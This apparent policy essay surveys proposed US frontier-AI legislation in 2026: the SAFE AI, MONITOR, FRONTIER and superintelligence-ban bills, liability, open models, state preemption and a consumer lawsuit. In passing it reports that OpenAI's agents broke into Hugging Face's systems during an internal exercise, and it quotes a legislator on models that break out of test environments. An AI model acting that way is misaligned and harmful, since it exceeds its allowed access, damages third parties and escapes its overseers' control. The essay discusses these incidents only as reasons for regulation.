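Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible, since a six-week delay could lose Anthropic sales and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

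Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A regulator can count chips, but it has to use judgment to decide whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, and he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about this. However, a cap could also slow safety research.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would be enough, while Lifland thinks it would take many years and wants an immediate pause and an international deal. But if negotiations failed and China kept racing, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

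### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress by December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further.

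| Bill | Sponsors | What sets it apart | Main concern it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations test models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Misuse and loss of control |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Nobody can release an advanced model without approval | Dangerous models reaching the public |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow | Self-improvement, as well as misuse and loss of control |
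| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new agency has written rules | Loss of control, and the power of AI companies |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* wanted. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources companies put into development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

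Another important part of the SAFE AI Act is testing models before companies use them internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal exercise, so a license required only at release would have come too late. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks AI will probably have fully trained its own successor by the end of that year.

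The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement but is stricter. The statement set conditions for lifting its prohibition, while *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the Act's ban as permanent. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

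The summary also defines superintelligence more loosely than usual, to include any system that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason magazine objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalize today's AI, and under this definition that is a good objection. The sponsors could fix the definition by raising the threshold. According to Reason, Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

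### Whether the bills cite researchers

The clearest citation of the letters is in the draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Sanders wrote in March. Its findings quote both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. The bill would halt construction of large AI data centers until Congress passed laws to protect workers, privacy and "the future of humanity," among other things.

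The people the bill quotes are mostly executives. Six of the ten warnings in its first list are about machines replacing workers, and they come from Elon Musk, Amodei, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Jim Farley of Ford. Geoffrey Hinton gives the only estimate of the chance of extinction. The bill uses the existential warnings as one argument among several, and its detailed conditions are mostly about electricity bills, pollution, union jobs and local consent.

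A press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a second bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as one that "responds directly to Pacing the Frontier." The bill would have CAISI track how well AI can do AI research, and let federal evaluators ask companies how much of that work no human had reviewed. The employees had asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible. The bill would supply only a way to measure the speed of AI development, which a regulator would need before it could enforce a limit.

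For the main bills, the evidence comes from their sponsors' statements. When Don Beyer and his colleagues released their outline, he cited "the growing chorus of warnings from experts" and recent incidents (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). One day after Amodei proposed independent monitors inside companies, Adam Schiff praised the idea and wrote that Congress must heed the call of AI experts and executives (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The July version of FRONTIER has no opening list of findings that could cite anyone. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) goes straight from the title to the definitions.

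A citation doesn't prove that the warning changed anyone's mind, because legislators often decide what they want and then look for experts who agree. The Whitesides bill is better evidence of influence than Sanders' findings, because it deals with the specific subject of the employees' letter and appeared within weeks of it.

Incidents may have had more effect than letters. Representative Sara Jacobs spoke of models that "break out of test environments," and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement also cited the Hugging Face attack. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Before that, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. Researchers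 had been warning them for years, so the new evidence probably mattered more than another warning would have, though the earlier warnings may have helped officials understand it.

### Different worries behind the same rule

Audits appeal to people with almost any worry about AI. Alessandro Perilli, who did not want any company to stop, told the MIT students that regulators should be able to examine new models. Amodei and Lifland want audits because they fear losing control of AI. Supporters of audits may disagree once the tests are drafted, since an auditor with a few weeks can't examine everything. Someone has to decide how much time to spend on bias in hiring and how much on biological weapons.

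Liability is similar. The deepfake letter called for software suppliers to pay for harm, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would help victims like Hugging Face. Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, so a careful company might pay nothing when its agents break into someone's servers.

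Liability deters small harms better than catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion in damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. After an extinction there would be nobody to sue. Someone who worries about fraud might therefore be satisfied with liability, while someone who fears extinction would want inspections as well. Amodei says he wants both liability and inspections.

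The same worry can also lead to rival measures. Amodei, Lifland and Sanders all cite loss of control, but Amodei asks for pacing, Lifland for a pause and Sanders for a permanent ban. To predict which measure someone will support, it helps more to know how long they think alignment will take, whether they expect China to cooperate, and how much they trust companies and governments.

### Open models and state laws

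Most surveyed AI researchers want advanced models to be open, meaning that anyone can download, run and change them. The risk of misuse is a reason to keep them closed. If a company discovers a danger in a closed model, it can withdraw the model or repair its safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open model, the company can't recall the copies, and a government order to halt the model would be almost useless. Users can also retrain an open model to ignore its safeguards. A regulator that licensed both kinds would therefore have good reason to demand more certainty that an open model is safe before approving it.

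Near-term worries give researchers reasons both to support and to oppose open models. People who make fake intimate images often use these models because nobody can switch them off. But a user who runs a model at home doesn't have to send private data to a company, and open models make it harder for a few companies to control the technology.

The EU AI Act compromises by exempting open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Most open models are therefore exempt, while the most capable face the same rules as closed models. This doesn't resolve the dispute, because researchers on both sides care most about the most capable models.

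State laws are a less obvious source of conflict. In June 2026, House legislators circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier models with bipartisan bills on workforce training, fraud, whistleblowers and other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, it could have overridden several state laws, including those on frontier developers. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought losing the state laws would make it do more harm than good.

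Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer known as thezvi, firmly opposes overriding state laws on frontier models but is open to overriding those on "content labeling, deepfakes or child safety," which he regards as ordinary regulatory questions. Someone worried mainly about deepfakes could reasonably see this as a bad bargain, because states have often acted first on them. People with these different concerns can end up at odds when legislators need something to trade, even though neither side opposes the other's laws.

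According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's rules on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the original FRONTIER Act, on July 23. That bill did not include the draft's provisions on workforce training and fraud. Splitting the draft may have made agreement easier, but it also left legislators without one bill that addressed both near-term and existential concerns.

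### A consumer law against frontier AI

People who fear catastrophe can also use laws written for ordinary harms. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, which people normally use against things like hidden fees and false advertising.

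These laws let a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice, so the plaintiffs don't need Congress to pass anything. But private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have already lost money or property, and a possible future extinction has not yet caused such a loss. In 2023, the state's supreme court ruled that an organization can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted resources to respond to the practice, which may help the nonprofits. The companies can also argue that legislators should decide whether to halt an entire industry. An order covering a narrower practice, such as releasing models without adequate tests, seems a more realistic goal.

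The suit quotes the companies' leaders warning that AI could threaten humanity. This gives executives a new reason to keep quiet, because a public warning may become evidence against their company.

### From proposals to enacted law

Researchers have visibly influenced bills, but very few of those bills have become law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had bills for an AI "kill switch," a superintelligence ban and safety rules, but no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). None of the three main frontier bills had become law by early December.

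The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed, but researchers' letters had little influence on it. Its most prominent supporters were teenage victims and Melania Trump, and it omits supplier liability, the deepfake letter's most distinctive demand.

California gives better evidence of influence. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked three academics, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to lead a group to advise the state on frontier AI. Its report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which is much less than a pause. All three are in SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. The law makes large developers publish their safety plans but doesn't require anyone's approval before a model's release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, says the law's effect will depend on implementation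 choices the state is still making.

The federal government has meanwhile gone further without a statute. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The White House's SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Outside audits were among the demands of the 2023 pause letter, so its signers are now getting part of what they wanted through executive action. A later president could withdraw such an order without asking Congress.
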